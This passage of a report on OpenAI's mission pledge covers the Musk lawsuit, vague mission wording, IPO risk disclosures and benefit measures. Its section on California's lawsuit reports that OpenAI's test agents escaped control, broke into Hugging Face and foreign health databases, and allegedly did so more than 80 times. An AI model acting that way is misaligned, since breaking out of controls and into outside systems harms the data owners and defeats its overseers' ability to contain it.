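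OpenAI argued that Musk had given his money without conditions and had later wanted control of the company for himself. Its lawyers also emphasized the nonprofit's stake in the company, worth about $200 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. His comparison leaves out that the nonprofit still owns a quarter of the company. But the size of that stake doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its pledge, since the founders had wanted the nonprofit to own the technology itself.

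An OpenAI witness also testified in the case that the cap on investors' profits set for the 2019 company was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive its share of the remainder only after that. The old terms gave the nonprofit about 2% of OpenAI's value up to the cap and everything above it. If a $250 billion cap had still applied in 2025, those terms would have been worth more to the nonprofit than its new 26% stake, leaving the warrant aside, once OpenAI's total value passed about $331 billion. At that value, the nonprofit would get about $86 billion either way, which under the old terms would be $5 billion from below the cap and $81 billion from above it. The same calculation with an invented cap of $2 trillion gave a break-even point of $2.65 trillion. The true break-even point is probably higher than $331 billion, because later investors negotiated their own caps. Microsoft's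 2023 investment alone entitled it to as much as $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025.

### A verdict about timing

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. The nine jurors were only advisory, and the judge would make the decision. She repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety and did not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it. Outside the jury's presence, she said that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI damages humanity, but "that is not this trial" (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026)).

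On May 18 the jurors took less than two hours to find, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from when he discovered the alleged breach of trust, or should have, so the claim was too old if he should have known by August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had announced the for-profit company in 2019 and Altman had sent Musk a summary of its terms the year before. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge agreed with the jury and immediately dismissed the claims.

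Both sides have exaggerated what the verdict means. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts", and that OpenAI is in fact a "mission-driven organization". But the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said that the only question was *when* Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, but nobody has found that they stole it. Savitt was right that a time limit is more than a technicality, because it protects people from opponents who save up old complaints for a convenient moment. However, whether Musk sued in time has no bearing on whether OpenAI abandoned its mission.

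The time limit makes it especially hard to sue over a pledge that a company might break gradually. Suppose a nonprofit gives up a little control every year for six years. A donor who sues after the first year will be told that nothing important has happened, while one who sues after the sixth may be told that the warning signs were obvious in the second. Musk had this problem in court, because he needed the 2019 company to look too harmless for him to have detected a breach, and the later deals to look like a betrayal.

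The legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, thought the case showed how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk was also a poor representative of humanity, since he owned a competing AI company. The judge called the whole trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building that company as a for-profit. Most donors who can afford years of litigation will have interests of their own, which OpenAI will point out.

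An attorney general doesn't have a rival business, but a private person can't easily force an attorney general to act. Musk named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in his lawsuit, and Bonta asked to be dismissed (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). He relied partly on the Eleventh Amendment, which limits lawsuits against states in federal courts.

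Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman reported that the judge suggested Musk might struggle, because the date by which he should have known was a question of fact. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Murray and Andhov expect it to consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps about the time limit. So even if Musk wins the appeal, a court would probably have to hold another trial before anyone ruled on the mission.

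### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group after OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days in July attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The suit relies on two laws. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards by assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that the company actually removed protections from the models it was testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The second is public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI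 said. Bonta argues that the tests endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

The complaint describes Hugging Face as one of many cases. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases containing health information, and that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

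That difference may be the most damaging part of the case, because it concerns OpenAI's honesty as well as its carelessness. But the count depends on how "loss of control" is defined, and an agent that opened one forbidden web page might count the same as an agent that broke into a hospital's records. OpenAI would have a reasonable defence if the 27 incidents included all the serious ones, but if it left serious ones out, its public statements about the problem were badly misleading.

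OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had responded openly, with technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

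Pusateri's point about other labs is a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all acknowledged that their models broke into outside systems during tests. It is a weaker answer to the claims themselves. Other labs' conduct doesn't excuse OpenAI's, and it has no bearing on whether OpenAI told the truth about its safeguards. Pusateri also points to what OpenAI has done since the attack, which could reduce the need for a court order but doesn't change whether the company's earlier statements were true.

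Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both organizations, together they would owe $400,000. If each of a million misled customers counted instead, they would owe $5 billion. An order about how OpenAI may test its models would probably matter more than the smaller sum, since it could slow the company's research.

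### What OpenAI has admitted and what courts have found

| Subject | What the accusers allege | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What a court has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move to a for-profit company | Altman and Brockman betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves | It moved the nonprofit's employees and nearly all its intellectual property to the company | Musk sued too late |
| The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards | Its models bypassed controls and got into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing yet |
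| Other losses of control | There were more than 80, and OpenAI kept most of them from the public | 27 in public and, according to the complaint, more than 80 to investigators | Nothing yet |
| The states' complaints about ChatGPT | It harmed children and encouraged violence and suicide, and OpenAI concealed the risks | No wrongdoing; it says it has built in protections for children | Nothing yet |

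OpenAI's acknowledgements are the most reliable evidence in the table, because a company rarely invents facts that make it look bad. The figure of 80 is less certain than the others because it comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told state investigators.

Several investigations are at an earlier stage. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI, days after it filed confidentially for its share sale (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). New York demanded records on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, health data, and its treatment of children and older people. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". In August, a separate group of 15 states asked OpenAI to explain the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and the Alabama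 Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, also ordered OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet and five other companies to explain how they test and limit the harm that companion chatbots could do to children. Orders and subpoenas like these show what officials are worried about, but they are not evidence that a company did anything wrong.

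### Why the states have not sued over the mission

Bonta's job includes supervising charities, so he could have accused the Foundation's directors of neglecting their charitable purpose, but he did not do so in either of his two claims.

He may simply have chosen the case that is easier to prove. The state could try to show that OpenAI misled people by comparing a promise of constant oversight with records of what OpenAI's staff were watching. If it claimed instead that OpenAI failed to benefit humanity, it would need to defend an interpretation of the pledge and usually a baseline for comparison, and OpenAI could point to a billion users who seem to like its products. A mission claim would also fit the facts poorly. Charity law is mostly about whether directors serve the charity loyally and carefully and use its assets for its purpose. A careless experiment by engineers at a subsidiary does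 not obviously break that law unless the directors knew, or should have known, about it.

Bonta's position may also have mattered. If he now argued that OpenAI's structure itself betrays the mission, the company would ask why he had accepted that structure a year earlier in return for the 2025 conditions. He could avoid that question by accusing OpenAI of breaking one of the conditions, but the most relevant one concerns the directors' reasons for safety decisions, and he would need to know what those reasons were.

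Other states have a simpler reason for their choice of laws. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so officials elsewhere have much less authority over its charitable purpose, but they can all protect their own residents from deception. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accused the company in June of hiding ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The states' choice of laws therefore doesn't show that they think OpenAI has kept its pledge.

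If California wins, the judgment's bearing on the pledge will depend on how the pledge is read. On the procedural reading, a finding that OpenAI broke its own published testing rules would come close to showing a breach. On the Pareto reading, the attack itself may be enough to show one. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, so Hugging Face and perhaps those customers are worse off unless OpenAI has made up their losses or they have gained as much from AI in other ways. The case is almost irrelevant on the distributive reading.

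The suit could also uncover evidence for a later claim about the mission, such as what the directors knew about the tests and why they approved them, if they did. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

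## How vague wording protects the developer

California is suing OpenAI over specific assurances about its safeguards, such as the claim that it tested dangerous models under constant oversight. OpenAI's much bigger promise, that AGI will benefit all of humanity, is harder to challenge because it is so vague. The vagueness protects OpenAI, but that doesn't show OpenAI chose the wording for that reason.

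### Four kinds of unclear wording

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. Altman wants prosperity to be "widely shared". Gains that went to ten people would not be widely shared and gains split equally among eight billion would be, but no number in between marks the change. Setting a threshold would solve this, even if it were slightly arbitrary, as countries do with the voting age.

Altman also wrote that people could hold power over superintelligence "in a decentralized way". This phrase is ambiguous, since it might mean many competing companies or many people using one company's product. As The Decoder noticed, Altman doesn't present competing providers as an alternative, so OpenAI can remain a central provider and still claim to be decentralizing power. Altman would have to choose one meaning to resolve the ambiguity, because setting a threshold wouldn't.

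A general word can cover many different things. Google DeepMind's mission is to benefit humanity, and a malaria cure and a funnier chatbot would both clearly be benefits. But DeepMind hasn't committed itself to producing either, and only a list of its specific obligations would change that.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the possibility that an unforeseen case will make it unclear whether even a carefully defined word applies. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Suppose AI makes most of today's work so cheap that it loses its economic value, leaving mainly work that customers want a human to do. The systems might then not count as AGI, because they had changed which work is economically valuable. No definition can prevent every such case, so someone has to decide them as they arise.

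Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe "the public interest" as open-textured too. They argue that AI companies and governments all endorse it, and that this apparent agreement hides how little those groups agree about what it requires.

### Why a developer might prefer vague wording

Vague wording could help a developer attract support from people with different aims, answer an accusation by appealing to a different reading of the pledge, and reduce its legal risk. If so, even a developer that intends to keep its pledge has a reason to word it vaguely.

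The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg made the best-known case for the first advantage in 1984. He argued that clarity doesn't always help an organization, because its members have conflicting goals. "Strategic ambiguity" lets them cooperate without settling their differences, which he called "unified diversity". An engineer who fears AI, an investor who expects to get rich from it and a doctor who hopes it will cure cancer can all work toward AGI that benefits all of humanity. Eisenberg thought ambiguity also made it easier for an organization to change and helped people in privileged positions keep them. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, a study of New Zealand's main science-funding agency, argues that communications staff can use ambiguity to manage competing demands.

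In 1972, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle modelled a candidate's vague platform as a gamble for voters. The same idea works for a company. Suppose safety-minded engineers value joining it at 10 if it puts safety first and 0 if it puts growth first. Growth-minded investors assign the opposite values, and both groups can get 6 elsewhere. A clear pledge to put safety first attracts only the engineers. If the mission is vague and everyone thinks the two outcomes equally likely, joining is worth 5 to each group, and neither joins. But if each group is 70% sure that the company secretly shares its priorities, joining is worth 7 to each, and both join.

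The two groups' probabilities add up to 140%, so they can't both be right, and one group will be disappointed. In this example, vague wording gains extra support only because people read their own hopes into it.

A vague mission protects a company much less once it has lost the public's trust. Eisenberg argued that ambiguity amplifies what people already think of a speaker, so admirers will interpret a vague mission generously and critics will see it as a cover. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, quotes a Reddit user who dismissed OpenAI's "fiduciary duty to humanity" as "typical corporate bs".

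Some scholars doubt that ambiguity is an advantage. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast Eisenberg's view with that of Alvesson and Sveningsson, who called ambiguity an "ugly" side of organizations and thought it very hard to fix because nobody knows what to remedy. That difficulty is bad for a manager, but it can help a company facing critics, who will struggle to demand a remedy if they can't agree on what is wrong.

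### Switching between readings

Suppose a developer has pledged to benefit all of humanity. A translators' union shows that its members have lost work and received nothing in return. The developer's spokesperson replies that the pledge was to spread benefits widely, and a hundred million people now get free translations. A year later, an economist shows that the richest tenth of people received 80% of the gains. The spokesperson replies that the pledge was to leave nobody worse off, and the shareholders' gains made nobody poorer. Then a journalist reveals that the company sold the police a system for identifying protesters, some of whom went to prison. The spokesperson responds by citing the free translations again.

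Each reply has some force on its own. The trouble appears when someone writes them all down.

| Charge | Pareto reading | Distributive reading | Side-constraint reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators lost work without compensation | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| The richest tenth received 80% of the gains | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| The police used the system against protesters | Breach | No breach | Breach |

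For every charge, the spokesperson can pick a reading of the pledge that excuses the developer, since every row contains one. But every column contains a breach, so the developer didn't keep its pledge on any of these readings. To show that it kept the pledge, the developer needed one reading that excuses every charge.

Both sides accept the facts here, so this trick differs from rescuing a claim by giving up an auxiliary assumption. A critic can expose the trick by asking, after the first reply, whether the developer will accept the distributive reading from now on, and by what measure. If it agrees, the economist's finding counts against it a year later. If it refuses, its first reply deserves little weight, because it claimed credit under a standard it doesn't accept.

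A developer may sincerely think that its pledge requires several things at once. The pledge is then harder to keep, because the developer has to meet every requirement.

OpenAI rarely commits to one interpretation of its pledge, so it is hard to show that it has switched to another. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns shares in the clothing company Patagonia, described a similar problem to Latsonas. He worries that the boards of public benefit corporations can invoke several competing aims while avoiding real scrutiny. Such a board can excuse disappointing either its shareholders or the public by citing the interests of the other.

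### Puffery

Courts usually reject claims based on "puffery", which is self-praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. "The best coffee in town" is puffery, but "our coffee contains no additives" is a factual statement that a laboratory can check.

In 1892, an English court held a company to a promise it had made in an advertisement. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company had offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. When Louisa Carlill caught it and claimed the money, the company argued that the advertisement was a "mere puff", not a serious promise. It lost because it had named a sum and announced that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious.

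Mission statements are usually too aspirational to support a claim that a company misled people. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected a lawsuit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who said the computer maker had misled them by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The court considered such a code "inherently aspirational".

A customer who sued because AGI had not benefited all of humanity would probably lose for the same reason. A claim that a particular test is under constant oversight is much closer to the claim that a coffee has no additives, which helps explain why state officials have concentrated on what OpenAI said about safety. Unfortunately, this distinction also rewards companies for saying less, because describing safeguards in detail exposes a developer to lawsuits that mere self-praise would not.

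A developer accused of misleading people can argue that its pledge was puffery. That defence doesn't cancel a charity's purpose. A broad purpose can still bind the charity's directors, as the judge in Musk's case noted about gifts for medical research. So the same sentence could be too general to be a false advertisement but definite enough to bind the OpenAI Foundation.

Latsonas is more doubtful about the Charter's "fiduciary duty". He compares it with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two men who had leased a property together. Salmon secretly took a new and more valuable lease for himself, and the court held that he should have told his partner and let him share it. Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty as broad as one to humanity could constrain anyone that way. It was clear what Salmon owed Meinhard, who was one man with a stake in one business, but humanity includes people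 whose interests conflict, such as the translator and the customers who no longer pay her.

### How OpenAI's wording has changed

OpenAI's nonprofit describes its mission every year on a tax form. Willison (2026) explains in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether the organization still deserves its tax exemption.

OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the form for 2024 attracted more attention than any other change. OpenAI had added the word only in 2022, although the forms had referred to "safe AI technology" from the start. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote incorrectly that every earlier filing had contained "safely". The headline's count is also slightly off, because the filings contain six versions and therefore five changes.

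| Wording on the tax form | Years covered | What a critic could have tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities" | 2016–2017 | Whether it published them |
| "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | 2016–2023 | Whether it made decisions for money |
| Benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | 2016–2023 | Whether it passed up a more even distribution |
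| "safe AI technology" | 2016–2023 | Whether its products were safe |
| AI that "safely benefits humanity" | 2022–2023 | Whether the benefits came with serious harm |
| AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | 2024 | Whether anyone missed out |

For a pledge about benefit, the loss of "evenly" may matter more than the loss of "safely", because a critic could have used "evenly" to argue that OpenAI owed people similar shares of the gains. "Broadly" in the Charter and "widely" in Altman's principles only require that many people get something.

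The new sentence is stronger in some ways, because "ensure" and "all" promise more than the earlier wording did. Until 2020 OpenAI's stated goal was to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity", which required only that it choose the path with the best odds. The Charter has the same mission sentence with a definition of AGI added, so OpenAI didn't invent it for the 2024 form. Dropping the phrase about financial return also made the form more accurate. OpenAI had created a for-profit company in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars, so for several years the form had described a financial independence that OpenAI no longer had.

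Gioino reports that Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, said it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission mentions it. The 2025 conditions partly address this concern by forbidding the directors of OpenAI Group to consider profit in decisions about safety and security. But the directors must consider only the mission in those decisions, and the mission doesn't include the word "safe".

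Several reports, including heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), mistook Altman's April 2026 principles for a new mission or a replacement for the Charter. Altman repeated the mission sentence unchanged and did not mention the Charter or say that he was replacing anything. OpenAI had promised California that it would publish the Charter, which was still on its website in August 2026. OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles and has not said which prevails if they conflict.

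index.vn reported that the commitments in the newer text are vaguer, and a simple count supports this. In the Charter, OpenAI uses "commit" or "committed" five times, including in its promise to assist a rival. In Altman's longer text the word appears once, where OpenAI is "committed to doing our part to make the future better than the past". Hardly any conduct would break that promise.

Two of Altman's promises are easier to test than most of the Charter. He said OpenAI would be open about changes to its principles and would loosen restrictions on its products "with more evidence". On the procedural reading, OpenAI would break the second promise if it removed a safeguard and could not say what it had learned since introducing it.

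OpenAI gains more room from Altman's warning that it may trade one principle for another. It can cite resilience when users complain that they have lost access to a model, and empowerment when other people complain that the model is dangerous. Both answers might be right, but Altman gives no rule for weighing the two principles against each other. He also uses "universal prosperity" to explain decisions that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small. The Decoder concluded that the principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business strategy.

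### What the companies tell investors

A company selling shares to the public has to choose its words more carefully. Under American law, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses from the company if its registration statement was false or misleading in an important way. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November offering, according to CBS News, so a misleading statement could be very expensive.

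In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) picked out the most striking warnings in the S-1, which are much gloomier than Anthropic's public benefit language.

| Subject | Anthropic's stated aims | Its warnings to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | To develop AI for humanity's "long-term benefit" | Its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
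| Wealth and power | Benefits "shared by everyone" | AI could concentrate both, within and between countries |
| Safety | To solve the technical problems of AI safety | Its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" |

These statements are consistent, just as a fire brigade can promise to try to save a house and warn that it may burn down. But the warnings limit the excuses Anthropic can make later. If AI concentrates wealth in a few countries, the company can't say that nobody could have foreseen it. This matters if a developer is judged by what it knew when it made its decisions.

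The risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Length is a poor measure of candour, because leaving out a warning can lead to a lawsuit and adding an unnecessary one rarely does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger. He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company wants to claim a big mission while sounding like a normal company.

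Mowshowitz and the reporters use different standards. The warnings are extreme for a share sale but mild compared with the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who reads that AI "could" pose such a risk would not guess that figure. Words like "could" and "may" are hard to prove wrong, but they can still mislead if the event has already happened. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet over filings that presented privacy failures only as a possibility. The shareholders alleged that Google had already found a flaw exposing users' data.

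Anthropic also uses a vague word on the filing's cover, where it states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, with the founders holding most of the votes, elect three more. The Trust also helps to nominate the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. "Generally" is accurate, but someone who read only the cover would overestimate the Trust's power in a dispute with the founders.

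Anthropic has also made some exact pledges. According to the Associated Press, it has promised a "public benefit" fund at least 5% of its stock, and its founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth. Anyone with the share records could check whether the fund received its 5%, but it is less clear what the fund would have to spend the money on.

OpenAI's filing is not yet available for comparison. The company submitted a draft confidentially in June 2026 and said a listing might take a while because some of its plans are "likely easier as a private company" (Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026)). Altman published a post at the same time arguing that AI should be broadly distributed (Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026)). He has since told employees to expect an offering "within the next year" (The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips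 as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*).

When the filing appears, the most useful part will be what OpenAI tells investors about how its mission could cost them money. A promise to stop competing and help a rival is an obvious risk to shareholders. If OpenAI warns them about it, the company still takes the promise seriously. If it doesn't, OpenAI either thinks the promise will never apply or doesn't consider it binding.

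### The case for open wording

A precise pledge can bind a developer to the wrong thing. In its first tax filings, OpenAI said it wanted to share its capabilities openly. In its later Charter, it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". If it had promised in 2016 to publish everything, it would now have to choose between breaking that promise and releasing models that can hack into other companies' computers.

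OpenAI could also have made a pledge that was too strict. In 2019 it was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, because it was unsure how the model would affect society. Altman now calls that worry misplaced. A promise never to release such a system would have kept a fairly harmless tool from the public.

Exact targets can also distort what a company does. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in 1998 that when a contract can't specify some important part of a job, it is often better to leave other parts unspecified too. If a developer promised to reach four billion users by 2030 but could find no comparable target for safety, its managers would have a reason to put gaining users ahead of safety.

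A vague claim may even be the most informative claim the public has reason to believe. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, a speaker knows a fact and wants the listener to overestimate it. Suppose the fact is how careful a developer is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The developer wants the public to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. The public can't trust an exact claim of 0.6, because a developer at 0.5 would make it too.

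A less precise claim can be believed. If developers below 0.3 call themselves "ordinary" and those above it call themselves "careful", the public will estimate 0.15 for the ordinary ones and 0.65 for the careful ones, which are the averages of the two groups. A developer at 0.3 wants the public to estimate 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so nobody gains by using the wrong word. If developers wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the public would learn nothing from any claim. This applies only to claims that nobody can check, so a developer that let outsiders audit it could make an exact claim and be believed.

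Practice can also fill in an open standard. Courts have worked out case by case what "reasonable care" requires of a driver, because nobody could have listed it all in advance. Cohen and Suzor argue that the meaning of the public interest should also stay open to revision as new uses of AI appear. They think this works only if people outside the company can organize, get independent information and challenge its decisions. Consultations run by the company are a weak substitute, because the company usually chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. In one such consultation, Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude.

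It also matters what is left vague. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a study of a cooperative, describes how ambiguous bylaws let members reinterpret their goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent. Ambiguous job descriptions, however, made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis. One cooperative is weak evidence about AI companies, but it is plausible that a developer can leave its aim open if it states exactly who makes each decision and what they must consider. OpenAI has done part of this with its Safety and Security Committee, but it hasn't defined "safety and security".

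### Telling strategic vagueness from honest vagueness

Private documents would be the best evidence that a developer chose vague wording on purpose. If staff used an exact definition of the mission among themselves while the company published a loose one, the looseness was probably deliberate. So far, the evidence about OpenAI's founding suggests it was not. In 2015 the founders wrote to each other that the technology would be "used for the good of the world", which is as loose as anything they published. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley really think their work is good for humanity, and might not even ask how to measure public benefit.

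Wording that was vague from the start could still have become useful to the developer later, so evidence about later edits matters too. A draft in which a lawyer had replaced "evenly" with "broadly" to avoid lawsuits would show that the vagueness was strategic, while a note explaining that nobody could work out how to measure evenness would show that the drafters honestly found it hard to be more precise.

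Critics could also compare a company's vague pledges with its precise commitments. OpenAI's warrant for the Foundation depends on a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years, while its pledge to the public has no figure or date. The difference may be less suspicious than it looks, because share prices are much easier to measure than benefits to humanity. A fairer comparison would use something OpenAI already measures. It publishes figures on how ChatGPT use is growing in poorer countries, so it could set a target for access there about as easily as one for sales.

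A developer's refusal to clarify its pledge can also be evidence that the vagueness is strategic. Suppose an honest developer would answer a reasonable question about its pledge with probability 0.7, and a strategic one with probability 0.2. An observer who thinks both types equally likely should become 73% confident that the vagueness is strategic after one refusal (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3)). A second refusal would raise this to 88% if it were independent of the first, but it often won't be, because the same cautious lawyer may have advised both.

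OpenAI has clarified its wording under pressure at least once, when it tightened the surveillance clause in its Pentagon agreement within days of announcing the deal. It has not clarified "unduly" in the Charter, although choosing a test for the word would require no new technology or data.

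## Proposals for measuring benefit

Judging whether AI "benefits all of humanity" requires measurement, whereas OpenAI could choose a test for "unduly" without collecting data. An indicator is a defined measurement, with a threshold and a date, for judging whether a developer is keeping its pledge. Delaware law, two attorneys general, several watchdogs and a group of academics have called for something like this, and Anthropic has begun to report on itself.

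### What makes an indicator a test

If a developer announced that a billion people use its products, that number wouldn't test its pledge to benefit humanity, because nobody has said what number would show that the developer had broken the pledge.

A number such as a user count can test the pledge only if someone specifies which reading of the pledge it measures. A billion users might be evidence that the benefits are widely shared, but not that nobody has lost. The developer also has to announce a threshold and a date before it knows the result, because otherwise it could choose a threshold it has already met. The threshold must also be one the developer could miss, which is unlikely if a company with a billion users promises to have half a billion next year.

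Someone who would lose nothing by reporting a bad result should check the number. Faking a pass should be about as hard for the developer as earning one. A company can easily raise its count of "active users" by including everyone who sees an AI-written summary above their search results. It can't easily pretend to have compensated 10,000 people, because they would complain if the money didn't arrive.

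Costly acts are less convincing as evidence when each side picks its examples afterwards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt the company, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and the end of its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters on biology questions, the delay of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. Amodei and Calvin had not agreed beforehand on what would count, so the exchange could not settle which list mattered more.

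### Money, activity, use and outcomes

Measures of benefit fall into four kinds. The table follows an invented programme to make childbirth safer.

| Kind of measure | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The developer gives rural clinics $5 million | The clinics buy equipment that nobody uses |
| Activity | It trains 400 nurses to use an AI system | The nurses are too busy to use it |
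| Use | The nurses consult it 30,000 times a month | Its advice is wrong, or they knew it already |
| Outcome | Fewer mothers die | Deaths fell because of a new road to the hospital |

The pledge is about whether mothers survive, but a developer has the least control over that and the most over what it spends. Measures of input and activity may be enough to show a breach if the developer owes only effort, but if it owes a result, showing a breach requires measuring outcomes.

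The OpenAI Foundation's plan to invest at least $1 billion in a year is an input measure. It specifies an amount and a period, so the Foundation could fail to meet it. But "invest", OpenAI's word, could mean approving grants or paying them, and so far the Foundation has reached $1 billion only if approved grants count.

Anthropic's account of how it meets its voluntary commitments mostly lists activities. For example, Anthropic pays outsiders through HackerOne when they find security flaws, and it has an email address for reporting safety problems. Both are sensible, but a test would need a measure of results, such as the share of serious reports that Anthropic resolved within 30 days.

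### What the law requires developers to report

Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must give the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit, the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress, objective facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

The reporting requirement for public benefit corporations (PBCs) is a better start than most of the voluntary proposals, because a company that states a standard and then reports the facts may have to report that it fell short. But the board both chooses the standards and assesses the results, so it could choose "number of research papers published" and pass every time. A PBC's certificate of incorporation or bylaws can require an outside standard or outside certification, but the law doesn't require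 either.

The law also doesn't require the statement to be public, as Not For Private Gain noted. That matters less for Anthropic, because anyone can now buy a share and receive the statement as a stockholder. OpenAI Group could share its statement with only the Foundation, Microsoft and other investors. Its first statement is not due until about October 2027.

The attorneys general required OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, but did not prescribe how to measure that progress. OpenAI seems not to have published its first report by early December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether the report will contain a real test.

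OpenAI has to send stockholders a statement that includes standards and facts, but the report it has to give the public might include neither. It could meet both duties by publishing the stockholders' statement every year. The first report matters most, because later ones will be hard to judge if it sets no objectives.

Even a simple duty to publish can expose a failure, as in the complaint Forlini reported about OpenAI's missing risk assessments. Readers can notice that a document is missing without a theory of human welfare, but if it is published, they still have to judge its quality.

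### What OpenAI's critics have asked for

In November 2025, just after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain named five things to watch over the next year. It wanted OpenAI's directors to take their duties to two organizations seriously. It wanted the nonprofit to appoint a new independent director with relevant expertise and an independent chief executive. It also wanted OpenAI to give the Safety and Security Committee proper resources and to tell the public more.

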